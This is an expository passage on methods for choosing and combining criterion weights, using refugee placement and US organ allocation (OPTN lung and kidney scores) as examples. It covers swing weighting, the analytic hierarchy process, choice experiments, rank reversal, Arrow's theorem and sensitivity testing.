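The example has so far assumed the official's weights of 0.5 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.3 for family. To defend these weights, an official would need a method for choosing them. One method is to ask people directly for their judgments. Another is to work backwards, either from choices people have made or from the results that different weights would produce.

### Swing weighting

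In swing weighting, the official first imagines a town that has, for every criterion, the worst level found in any town on the list. It offers a 30% chance of work and none of the cultural life the family wants, and the relatives live five hours away. The official then says which one criterion it would matter most to improve from its worst level to its best. If that is the chance of work, improving it from 30% to 60% gets a rating of 100.

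The official then rates the other moves against it. Bringing the relatives from five hours away into the same town gets 60, which means that it is worth 60% as much as the better chance of work. Going from the worst cultural life to the best gets 40. The ratings add up to 200, so the weights are:

- jobs: 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5
- family: 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3
- culture: 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2

The official can check the answers by turning them back into a trade-off. A rating of 60 for closeness means that having the relatives in town is worth 60% of a 30-point rise in the chance of a job, or 18 points. If the official would give up only 10 points to have the relatives in town, the rating should be about 33.

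The main advantage of this method is that the question includes both ends of each scale, so the weights suit the scales. If the office widened the job scale to run from 0% to 100%, the official would compare closeness with a much larger improvement in work. A consistent official would then rate closeness at 18 and culture at 12, and the towns would stay in the same order.

The ratings are rough, but small differences in them can change the result. If the official had rated culture at 30 instead of 40, A would have beaten B by 0.53 to 0.52. Few people could say with confidence whether a better cultural life is worth 30% or 40% as much as a better chance of work.

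### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses simpler judgments. People compare two criteria at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (vastly more important). Suppose the official says that jobs are 3 times as important as culture and twice as important as family, and that family is twice as important as culture. Each row of the table compares one criterion with all three.

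| | Jobs | Culture | Family | Cube root of the row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.54 |
| Culture | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Family | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

To get the weights, the official multiplies the three numbers in each row, takes the cube root, and divides each result by their sum, 3.37. (Saaty used a different calculation, the table's principal eigenvector, but with three criteria it gives the same weights.)

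The answers don't quite fit together. If jobs are twice as important as family, and family is twice as important as culture, jobs should be 4 times as important as culture, but the official said 3. Saaty's consistency check measures how serious this is. For the jobs row, the official multiplies each comparison by the weight of the criterion it refers to and adds the results: 1 × 0.540 + 3 × 0.163 + 2 × 0.297 = 1.62. Dividing by the weight on jobs gives about 3.009, and the other rows give the same. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of criteria. The consistency index is

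(3.009 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.0046

Saaty divided this index by the average index for tables filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. The ratio here is about 0.01, well below his usual limit of 0.10. A low ratio shows that the answers agree with one another, but people can answer consistently and still reject the resulting weights when they see them.

These three answers are the ratios of the official's swing ratings, rounded to whole numbers. The ratings made jobs 2.5 times as important as culture and 1.67 times as important as family, and family 1.5 times as important as culture. The rounding alone changes where the family goes, because A now scores 0.54 and B 0.52.

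Critics' more basic objection is that people must say which good is more important without being told how much of each is at stake, so their answers lack the scale that a weight needs. Defenders reply that people have typical amounts in mind when they answer, and that a well-written question can state the amounts. The second point is a good one, but a question that states the amounts is close to swing weighting in pairs.

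### A public exercise on kidneys

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating donor organs, asked participants in 2022 how a new kidney score should rank patients, using the analytic hierarchy process. OPTN tried to make amounts of waiting time and distance concrete by having participants compare brief profiles, such as a patient who had waited 10 to 15 years or one a short drive from the donor's hospital (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*). Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN reworded the nearby patient's profile to tell participants to assume that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. The designers evidently found that the importance of being nearby depends on how far away the other patient is.

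The eight criteria gave participants 28 pairs to judge. They ranked medical urgency, defined as a patient no longer being able to have dialysis, first and closeness to the donor last. Their comments raised considerations that the scale left out. One wanted to know whether the patient might regain access to dialysis, and several thought that such patients needed an exception process rather than points. Another wrote that a "Prior Living Donor wins every time", meaning someone who had once donated an organ, which is a priority rule that no number from 1 to 9 can express.

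About 65% of the 431 participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% came from the general public or other groups. A simple average therefore mostly reflected the views of hospital staff. OPTN also published an average that gave each of six groups equal influence, but this made each member of the public count for dozens of times as much as each hospital worker. Larkin warned the kidney committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

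### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, people don't have to put numbers on anything. Researchers show them pairs of options that differ in several respects, ask which they prefer, and estimate what the choices imply. A common model gives each option a value V and assumes that the chance of someone choosing the first option over the second is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

Suppose families choose between pairs of towns, and the best-fitting model adds 0.05 to V for each percentage point of job chance and 0.9 for having relatives in town. Having relatives in town is then worth as much as 18 percentage points of job chance (0.9 ÷ 0.05). If two towns were alike in everything else, the model predicts that 71% of families would choose the one with the relatives.

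The method avoids the main objection to asking about importance, because respondents can see how much of each good is at stake. But the estimate is a kind of average, so if half the families would give up 36 points to be near relatives and the other half would give up none, it could be about 18, which suits neither half. Who makes the choices also matters, because families would answer according to what they want for themselves, and voters according to what they want for the families or from them.

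*How Economic, Humanitarian, and Religious Concerns Shape European Attitudes Toward Asylum Seekers* (2016), by Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner, reports a large experiment of the second kind. The researchers asked 18,000 eligible voters in 15 European countries to judge 180,000 profiles of asylum seekers. The profiles varied at random in nine respects: age, gender, country of origin, religion, previous occupation, language skills, reason for migrating, particular vulnerabilities, and consistency of asylum testimony. Because religion varied independently of the other attributes, the researchers could separate its effect from those of nationality or occupation.

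Voters favored people with better job prospects, consistent testimony and severe vulnerabilities, such as a history of torture. They were also about 11 percentage points less likely to accept a Muslim than a Christian with an otherwise similar profile, which the researchers attributed to anti-Muslim bias.

The study was designed to describe attitudes, and nobody proposed using it to set points. But if a government converted the estimates into a selection score, it would give a Christian more points than a Muslim with the same occupation, history and testimony. The Refugee Convention prohibits states from discriminating among refugees by religion, and the result would be unjust even without that rule.

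Removing religion from the score would remove the most obvious part of the problem, but some of the same hostility could remain in the weights on country of origin or language. Even in an experiment that never mentioned religion, many respondents would presumably guess it from the country. Surveying a different mix of people would probably not help much, since preferences were similar across countries, age groups, levels of education and political views. A government that wants to use public preferences has to decide beforehand which ones may count.

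### What the old lung rules implied

The same statistics can extract weights from decisions an organization has already made. OPTN did this when it began to replace its rules for donor lungs. Under the old rules, a computer sorted patients into 36 ordered classes by distance, age and blood type, and then by medical score within each class. The rules contained no explicit weight for distance, but for lungs from adult donors, everyone at a hospital within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before anyone farther away, however ill.

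Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, treated each computer-generated ranking of patients as a series of choices. They used 6,466 rankings from 2018 for adult donors, each with about 400 patients, and looked for the additive score that most closely reproduced them. In that score, 25 points on the 0-to-100 medical scale counted as much as being 143 nautical miles closer to the donor.

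The researchers judged each criterion's importance by calculating how much a patient's total could change as that criterion went from its worst value to its best. Distance accounted for 81% of the criteria's combined range. James Alcorn, a policy strategist at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the network, recalls in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that many people were "shocked" by how much distance counted.

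However, the 81% depends on the range of distances in the data, where the farthest patient was 4,415 nautical miles away. The second column of percentages below uses the same trade-off rates but a maximum distance of 1,000 nautical miles.

| Criterion | Share with distances up to 4,415 miles | Share with distances up to 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81% | 48% |
| Medical score | 10% | 27% |
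| Blood type match | 5% | 14% |
| Age under 12 | 4% | 11% |

Distance is still the largest factor, but it is much less dominant. The 143-mile figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on how far away the farthest patient on the list is.

Even that figure is a blend that no official chose. Under the old rules, distance didn't matter within a zone but outweighed everything else between zones. A patient 200 miles away with a medical score of 50 came before one 251 miles away with a score of 90. The estimated score reverses that order, giving the first patient 1.61 and the second 2.85. It reproduces most of the old ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, but not at the zone boundaries that critics most disliked.

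Stewart and colleagues cautioned that the results may not reflect what policymakers had intended. They saw the main use of such weights as comparison with the weights people would want, and OPTN used them that way, alongside a public comparison exercise on lungs in 2020. A resettlement agency could do the same with its placement records. If it learned that its staff had in effect treated a sister as worth 3 points of job chance, or 50, it would have a specific figure to discuss. It would be a mistake to adopt that figure just because it described past practice, which may include habits and prejudices that nobody would defend.

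### Tuning the lung weights to outcomes

People who set weights usually care about the results, which are hard to foresee. Raising the weight on distance reduces flights but also changes who dies waiting for a transplant. OPTN's committees used to guess at a policy, have it simulated, and revise it. The previous overhaul of the kidney rules took about ten years and well over 30 simulated policies.

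Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe how they reversed the procedure for lungs. The committee first settled the criteria and their scales. The researchers then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and simulated each 20 times, using records of 6,546 patients and 3,326 donated lungs from 2009 to 2011. From the results they fitted simple formulas that predict deaths, travel distances and other outcomes from the weights. The formulas were accurate enough to stand in for the simulator, and a computer could search them in seconds. It could then solve problems of the form

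minimize D(w) subject to Tᵢ(w) ≤ bᵢ

where w is a set of weights, D is the number of deaths on the waiting list, each T is another outcome, such as the median travel distance, and b is the most of it that the committee will accept. The committee supplies the limits and the computer finds the weights.

To set the weight on distance, the researchers let the median travel distance rise in steps and found the fewest deaths possible at each step. Deaths fell quickly at first, but beyond about 175 nautical miles, further travel saved few lives. The best policy at that point gave distance a weight of about 10%. To set the weight on being a child, they calculated the lowest transplant rate for children that each weight could produce, whatever the other weights were. A weight of 10% was enough to keep children's access at its existing level, and the rate leveled off between 15% and 20%. An earlier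 informal analysis had suggested 30%.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the weights that took effect in March 2023. The last column shows the basis for them.

| Criterion | Weight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list without a transplant | 25% | Committee's judgment that the two kinds of survival should count equally |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% | The same judgment |
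| Being hard to match by blood type, immune system or height | 15% | Further simulations |
| Being under 18 (20%) or a previous living donor (5%) | 25% | Simulations, for the children's 20% |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10% | Simulations |

So the two largest single weights did not come from the optimization. The committee told the researchers to treat the two kinds of survival equally, although the old medical score had counted survival on the waiting list twice as heavily. (OPTN's board voted in November 2025 to raise the weight on closeness to 15%.)

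### How well the lung predictions held up

The researchers' simulations predicted about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list. Independent simulations using newer data predicted 40% fewer, a fall from 435 to 260, according to Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021). The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports early results under the new score, with more transplants, fewer deaths on the waiting list and no loss in short-term survival after transplants.

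Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) report in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* that the first version of the score unintentionally put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage, and OPTN had to correct it. This happened even though the simulations behind the 10% weight had ruled out any policy that widened the gaps between blood types, so a policy that meets such a limit in simulation may not meet it in practice.

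In the simulator, hospitals accepted and declined organs as they had under the old rules, which is one reason to expect such failures. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that hospitals, doctors and patients respond strategically when the rules change, and that more data about the past can't solve this. Immigration points would have the same problem. If Canada tuned its points to the earnings of past immigrants, future candidates would change their jobs, language courses and perhaps travel plans to score higher.

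### Fifty thousand kidney policies

OPTN's kidney committee used the answers from the 2022 exercise to choose its first weights, then simulated deliberately extreme versions to see what each weight did. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2023) reports some of the results. More weight on closeness to the donor reduced travel, but it reduced transplants for patients whose immune systems reject most kidneys. Less weight on waiting time reduced transplants for Black patients. Asking people whether waiting time is more important than closeness would not have revealed these effects.

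The committee then turned to the optimization method. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds, which let them simulate 50,000 policies. Committee members could use an interactive website to choose the outcomes they wanted and see which weights would produce them.

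The committee's goals included fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer failed transplants and smaller differences between races, sexes, regions and blood types. It also set limits, such as requiring that children receive at least as many transplants as under the existing rules. Several policies were still possible, and Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, lists four. They differ in how far kidneys may travel and how many must go to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival.

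| | Policy A2 | Policy B2 | Policy C2 | Policy D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum median travel distance, relative to existing rules | 100% | 110% | 110% | 125% |
| Minimum transplants for patients with the longest expected survival, relative to existing rules | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Weight on closeness to the donor hospital | 7.9% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Weight on waiting time | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
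| Weight on medical urgency | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Weight on being hard to match because of antibodies | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The effect of a weight depends on the criterion's scale and on the other weights, so these weights shouldn't be read as a list of priorities. Antibodies get 40% of the weight, more than four times as much as medical urgency, which participants in the public exercise had put first. The committee's aim was for the most sensitized patients, who can accept almost no donor's kidney, to get at least as many transplants as before. The scale gives most of the 40% only to them, so the criterion adds little for everyone else. Policies B2 and C2 allow the same amount of travel but put different weights on closeness, because their other weights differ.

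In *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, a study of how OPTN developed the new scores, Weimer (2025) concludes that the weights changed from mainly statements of value into design features in an optimization exercise. This description fits the kidney figures well but applies less fully to the lung score, where the equal weights on the two kinds of survival remained a direct judgment about what should count.

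### Choosing among the outcomes

The change makes it easier to see what people are deciding. Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that people debating weights are "mixing apples & oranges" with little intuition to guide them, but can have useful opinions about how many deaths or flights to accept. A placement office could do the same. Suppose it simulated placing last year's 1,000 families under three different weights on closeness to relatives and got these hypothetical results.

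| Weight on family | Families with somebody in work | Families living near relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 380 | 500 |
| 0.4 | 330 | 550 |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 places ten more families near relatives for each working household lost. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 places only one more. Anyone who thinks a working household is worth more than one such placement but fewer than ten would choose 0.3, so people who disagree considerably about the value of relatives could still agree on the weight. The same reasoning is the best argument for the lung committee's 10%, which sits where the gains from further travel become small. If the curve had bent more gently, people with different views would have chosen different points on it, and more computation would not have settled their disagreement.

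The kidney committee's four policies show that people usually still have to make such a choice. The computer can find the best weights once somebody has decided whether kidneys may travel 10% or 25% farther, but it can't make that decision. The list of goals can also change. In September 2023 OPTN's board told the committee to reduce the number of donated kidneys that nobody uses, and in January 2025 the committee was preparing to revise its goals and optimize again.

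Some value judgments also become harder to find because they are built into the predictions that feed the score. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 127 articles on US organ allocation and found that designers had concentrated on predictive accuracy and neglected the ethics of which variables to include. For example, the original index of kidney quality rated a kidney as riskier if the donor was Black, which led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. Removing race hardly affected the accuracy of the predictions. A committee that adjusted only the weights would have missed this problem.

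Tuning also gives more weight to outcomes that a simulator can predict. The lung researchers concentrated on deaths on the waiting list partly because survival after a transplant was harder to forecast. In refugee placement, an office could simulate employment and distance from relatives reasonably well, but it has too few records to simulate cultural life. If it tuned all its weights to the outcomes it could simulate, cultural life would get a weight close to zero, except where it helped people find work. The office would do better to tune the balance between jobs and family, and set the weight on culture by asking people how much chance of a job they would give up for it.

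## Combining the scores and testing the ranking

An office should add scores for jobs, culture and family only if these goods trade off in a particular way. The weights determine how much each score counts in the sum, but they don't show whether adding the scores is appropriate.

### What adding assumes

As the dialysis example showed, adding scores lets a large enough gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another. It also means that the trade-off rate between two goods can't depend on the level of a third. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, call this condition "independence". If two options are alike in some respect, that respect should not affect which is better.

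The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that the reverse also holds, under some technical conditions. If there are at least three criteria and someone's preferences pass this test for every group of criteria, a suitable sum can represent those preferences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought the condition into decision analysis in their 1976 textbook, and Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, still treat it as enough to justify using a sum.

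Real families may not pass the test. Suppose one town has a mosque and offers a 45% chance of work, while another has no mosque and offers 55%. A family with relatives close to both towns might choose the one with better job prospects. If its relatives were far from both, it might choose the town with the mosque, because that might be the only place where it would find company. In a sum, the relatives add the same amount to both towns in each case, so the same town must score higher in both cases, and no set of weights can match both choices.

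Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They also report a common reply, that such cases almost always show that the criteria were badly chosen. This reply works fairly well for the mosque. The mosque offers both worship and company, and relatives offer company too. An official could therefore score worship and company separately, and count company as present if either source provides it. The official would then also have to measure company, which is harder to measure than the distance to a mosque. Canada's ranking system deals with a similar problem by giving points for combinations. The candidate in the earlier calculation got 50 points for having both a degree and strong English, and neither alone would have earned those points.

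Debreu's result also guarantees only that suitable scales exist. An office that picks its scales for convenience and then adds may still get the wrong order. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe how to build the scales from trade-offs instead. Suppose a family would accept a fall in its chance of work from 42% to 30%, or from 62% to 42%, to have relatives in town instead of five hours away. The two falls are worth the same to this family, so they should take the same amount off the score, although one is 12 percentage points and the other is 20. The straight job scale in the three-town example would wrongly take more off for the larger fall.

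### Balanced options that never win

In a hypothetical set of four towns, the first has the best possible score for jobs and the worst for culture and closeness to relatives. The second is best only for culture, and the third only for closeness to relatives. The fourth scores 0.3 on all three criteria.

| | Jobs | Culture | Family | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs town | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.33** |
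| Culture town | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0.33** |
| Family town | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0.33** |
| Even town | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Because the three weights add up to 1, the even town's total is always 0.3, and at least one weight must be a third or more. The town that is best on the criterion with that weight has a total of at least 0.33. The even town therefore never ranks first, even though it scores higher than each of the other towns on two of the three criteria.

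Tofallis (2014), in *Add or multiply?*, calls this the "linearity trap", a name he takes from the decision theorist Milan Zeleny. He also describes a case from Poland, where a new law on public tenders required more openness about the weights. Organizers found they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

Adding the scores does not exclude every balanced option, since a town with 0.34 on every criterion could win under some weights. If the scores measure value correctly, the town at 0.3 may not offer enough. People who think it should win probably believe that the first improvements from a very low level matter most, and an office can build that into the scales. If it takes the square root of every score, the town at 0.3 gets 0.55 on each criterion, while the 0s and 1s stay the same. The town then wins unless one criterion has more than 0.55 of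 the weight. The office would have to defend the new scale, for instance with evidence that going from no relatives within reach to relatives a few hours away brings more than half the benefit of having them in town.

### Multiplying, the worst score and strict order

An office can also combine the scores without adding them. The table shows the results of applying three other rules to the original towns. Any rule that uses weights uses the official's weights of 0.5 for jobs, 0.2 for culture and 0.3 for family.

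| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weighted scores | 0.50 | **0.54** | 0.38 |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | **0.49** | 0 |
| Take the worst score | 0 | **0.30** | 0 |
| Strict order, jobs first | **1st** | 2nd | 3rd |

To multiply, the official raises each score to the power of its weight:

V = v₁^w₁ × v₂^w₂ × v₃^w₃

Multiplying the scores favors balance, since a very low score on one criterion pulls down the whole product, and a zero makes it zero. It makes little sense to rule out C this way, because its 0 for jobs stands for a 30% chance of work. Tofallis explains that multiplying requires scales on which 0 means none at all. With the original job percentages, C rises to 0.46 and B falls slightly to 0.47, so the two are almost level.

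Multiplying has an advantage for quantities with a true zero, such as income or the chance of a job. The ranking stays the same whether the office measures income in dollars or thousands of dollars, so the office doesn't have to choose where the scale ends. Each weight then determines how much a percentage change in one criterion changes the combined score. With a weight of 0.5 on jobs, a 1% rise in the chance of work (from 50% to 50.5%, say) raises the combined score by about 0.5%. This advantage doesn't apply to cultural life, which has no obvious zero.

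The two rules often agree in practice. Tofallis multiplied the published figures for 83 British business schools and compared the resulting ranking with a league table that added standardized scores. On average, a school moved by less than one place. The rules are most likely to disagree when options combine very high and very low scores, as A and C do.

Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that changing the scales turns a product into a sum, since multiplying positive numbers gives the same order as adding their logarithms. Like adding, multiplying therefore can't represent the family whose need for a mosque depends on where its relatives live.

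Judging each town by its worst score gives the most protection against a bad result on one criterion, but it ignores the town's other scores. A town with 0.31 on all three criteria would beat a town with 1 for jobs, 1 for culture and 0.3 for closeness. The rule has no weights, but it relies on the strong assumption that scores can be compared across criteria, so that town B's 0.3 for closeness is worse than its 0.5 for jobs.

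With a strict order, the official uses culture and family only to break ties on jobs, so even a tiny difference in job chances decides the result. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, discusses the same rule for choosing between scientific theories and adds two objections. Somebody has to rank every criterion, even the minor ones, and the data for the top criterion usually contain errors. If the forecast job chances are 46% in one town and 45% in another, the true order could easily be the reverse, yet the official would have to send the family to the first town.

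### How an irrelevant option can change the order

Suppose somebody adds town D to the official's list. It has no jobs, no cultural life and no relatives, so nobody would send the family there. The worst job chance on the list is now 0% instead of 30%, so the official rescales the job scores to 1 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for C.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total before D joins the list | 0.50 | **0.54** | 0.38 | – |
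| Total after D joins the list | 0.50 | **0.665** | 0.63 | 0 |

A and C have changed places because a town that was never a serious option widened the job scale. This is called rank reversal. If B were full, the family would now go to C instead of A.

Removing options can have the same effect. Tofallis gives an example with five job candidates and four equally weighted criteria, in which the recruiter divides each figure by the highest one for that criterion. When the recruiter drops the two lowest-ranked candidates and repeats the calculation, the order of the remaining three is reversed, so drawing up a shortlist could change who is hired.

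Rank reversal also lets officials manipulate the ranking. An official who wanted the family to go to C could add a town to the list that had no chance of being chosen, without changing any weights. Fixing the scales in advance prevents this.

An office can't use that remedy if it replaces each town's score on a criterion with a rank, since a rank always depends on which other towns are on the list. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in *Beyond Arrow* when they tested language models, the software behind chatbots. On a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, they ranked the models by accuracy, speed and answer length, then averaged each model's ranks. In 44 of the subjects, adding another model could reverse the order of two others.

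### Arrow's theorem with criteria instead of voters

Combining three rankings, by jobs, culture and closeness, would be convenient because it seems to avoid the hard judgments about scales and weights. An official may be confident that B has more cultural life than C without being able to say how much more.

One way is to count criteria as if they were votes. B is ahead of A on culture and closeness and ahead of C on jobs and culture, so it wins both comparisons. But suppose that the relatives lived nearer to A than to B. The rankings would then be:

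- jobs: A, B, C
- culture: B, C, A
- closeness: C, A, B

A now beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. These comparisons form a circle, so they don't give the official a ranking. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in voting.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem. His theorem concerns voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that it also applies to criteria if the matching conditions are appropriate for them. Applied to towns, the conditions are:

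- The rule can handle any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, with ties allowed but no circles.
- A town that is ahead on every criterion is ahead overall.
- No single criterion settles every comparison in which it favors one town.
- The overall order of two towns depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

With two or more criteria and at least three towns, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all five conditions. Comparing towns by how many criteria each one wins can produce a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging ranks lets a third town affect the order of two others. If the criteria are applied in strict order of priority, the first overrides the rest.

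One response is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination. In the original example, with the towns in the order A, B, C, each criterion has one best town, and the towns get steadily worse on either side of it. Economists call such rankings single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that counting votes never produces a circle when all the rankings are single-peaked along the same order and the number of voters is odd. Moving the relatives nearer to A broke the pattern, because B became worse for closeness than both A and C.

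An office can check its own data for this pattern but may not find it. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and the pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them (about 41%). When they searched for circles among sets of three measures, they found at least one in 51 subjects. Because they were looking for circles, this shows that circles are possible in most subjects but not how common they are.

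The philosopher Susan Hurley had a more basic objection to requiring that the rule handle every combination of rankings. Voters can change their minds, but a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing moral reasons doesn't have to handle the other possible rankings. This is a good point about a single decision, but it has less force for a placement office, which applies one rule to hundreds of families. Closeness to relatives ranks the same three towns differently for each family, so the rule has to work for many combinations, if not every one.

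### More information, and more to defend

The economist Amartya Sen avoided this problem by using more information than rankings. Suppose that the chance of a job in B rises from 45% to 58%. A is still the best town for jobs, so no ranking changes, and a rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer as before. But in an additive score with weights of 0.6 for jobs and 0.2 each for culture and family, B's total rises from 0.56 to 0.82 and passes A's 0.60.

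Okasha explains that an additive score with fixed scales breaks Arrow's last condition. That condition in effect requires both that other towns not affect the comparison and that only the rankings count. The score meets the first requirement but not the second.

Sen showed, however, that measuring the size of the differences on each criterion doesn't remove the impossibility unless the measurements are also comparable with one another. Knowing that B has gained 13 points of job chance doesn't help the official until somebody says how those points compare with living near an aunt. The weights and scales supply this comparison, so the additive score escapes Arrow's theorem only because somebody has judged, for example, that full closeness makes up for 18 points. People who think no such comparison is possible, a view discussed earlier, won't accept this solution.

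Okasha doubts that every criterion can provide this much information. He thinks a scientific theory's accuracy can often be measured precisely, while its fruitfulness may allow only a ranking. Jobs and cultural life seem to differ in much the same way. He also notes that richer information leaves many acceptable rules and no obvious way to choose among them. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about the towns, use rules that meet Sen's version of Arrow's conditions, and still send the family to different places.

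Grading requires less information than full measurement. The official could call each town good, acceptable or poor on each criterion and then take the middle grade. If A is good for jobs but poor for culture and closeness, its middle grade is poor. If B is acceptable for jobs, good for culture and poor for closeness, its middle grade is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But "acceptable" for jobs must be about as good as "acceptable" for culture, so the official still has to compare criteria, though more roughly. The rule also produces many ties.

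### Testing the weights and the facts

People can reasonably dispute the judgments behind the result, so an office should test how much the result changes under different judgments. The most general test covers every possible set of weights. If the official treats all sets of three weights that add up to 1 as equally likely, A ranks first in about 20% of cases, B in 50% and C in 30%.

It would be wrong to report this as a 50% chance that B is the best town, because the figure counts weights nobody would defend, such as 0.9 for culture, as heavily as any others. Suppose everyone involved agrees that jobs should weigh at least as much as family, and family at least as much as culture, as in the official's own weights.

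| Weights included | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible weights | 20% | **50%** | 30% |
| Jobs at least as heavy as family, family at least as heavy as culture | **74%** | 25% | 2% |

A now wins in about three-quarters of cases, although B still wins under the weights the official chose. The percentages show whether a result is sensitive to the weights, but they depend heavily on which weights the office includes. An office that publishes the percentages should say which weights it included and why.

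It is more useful to report the weights at which the winner changes. If cultural life is worth up to 12 points of job chance, as in the official's original policy, B wins if full closeness to relatives is worth between 10 and about 32 points. A wins below 10, and C wins above 32. A parent can then decide which range fits their family. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) similarly recommends identifying the thresholds at which accuracy outweighs privacy or fairness in medical diagnostic software.

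The factual estimates need testing too. In points of job chance, B's total is 62.4 and A's is 60, so A should rank above B if the true chance of work in B is below 42.6% instead of the forecast 45%. An error of that size is quite likely, because the forecasts of placement tools have proved so uncertain. B stays ahead across a fairly wide range of views about the value of relatives, but a small error in the job forecast could reverse the ranking. The official would therefore learn more by checking the labor market in B than by discussing the weights further.

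An office can also present the options without ranking them. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers and recorded deaths, travel distances and differences between regions. They could discard any policy that another matched or beat on every outcome, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This approach would keep the even town on the list, although no weighted sum can select it.

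### Stated weights and actual influence

A robustness test may show that a criterion with a large weight hardly affects the ranking, which happens when the options barely differ on it. Suppose an office gives jobs half the weight, but most families would have almost the same chance of work in any of its towns. The next table uses the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average, and assumes that the three criteria are uncorrelated.

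| Criterion | Stated weight | Standard deviation of scores | Share of the variation in totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Culture | 0.2 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Family | 0.3 | 0.40 | 77% |

To get the last column, the office multiplies each criterion's weight by the standard deviation of its scores, squares the result and divides by the sum of the three squares. Jobs have the largest weight but account for only 3% of the variation.

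Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, found large gaps of this kind in published indices. They measured a criterion's influence by how much the variance of the totals (the square of the standard deviation) would fall, on average, if that criterion were held fixed. In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the teacher-student ratio had a weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had 10%. Yet holding recruiters' opinions fixed would have reduced the variance by about 54%, compared with 20% for the teacher-student ratio.

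A criterion can reasonably have little influence on an allocation score. If every town offers nearly the same chance of work, jobs shouldn't decide where a family goes. The office can keep the weight but should change its public description, because "jobs count for half" would lead most people to expect much more than 3%.

Correlation between criteria can have a similar effect even when the scores vary equally. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with research, each has nearly three times the influence of research. The same could happen in placement, since relatives often live where a community with the same language and religion already exists. Culture and family would then tend to favor the same towns, and together they could outweigh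 jobs by more than the weights suggest.

Adjusting the weights can't always correct this. Paruolo and colleagues found that in most of the indices they examined, no set of non-negative weights would give the criteria the importance the designers claimed for them.

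## Using the preferences of the people being placed

To score a town's cultural life, an official has to guess how much a mosque, a football club or a street of Arabic speakers matters to a particular family. If the office instead asks the family to rank the towns, the family can weigh its own religious life and relatives against work, and no official has to score them. But several families may want the same town, and the state may want more of them employed than their choices would produce.

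### What families know, and what they may not

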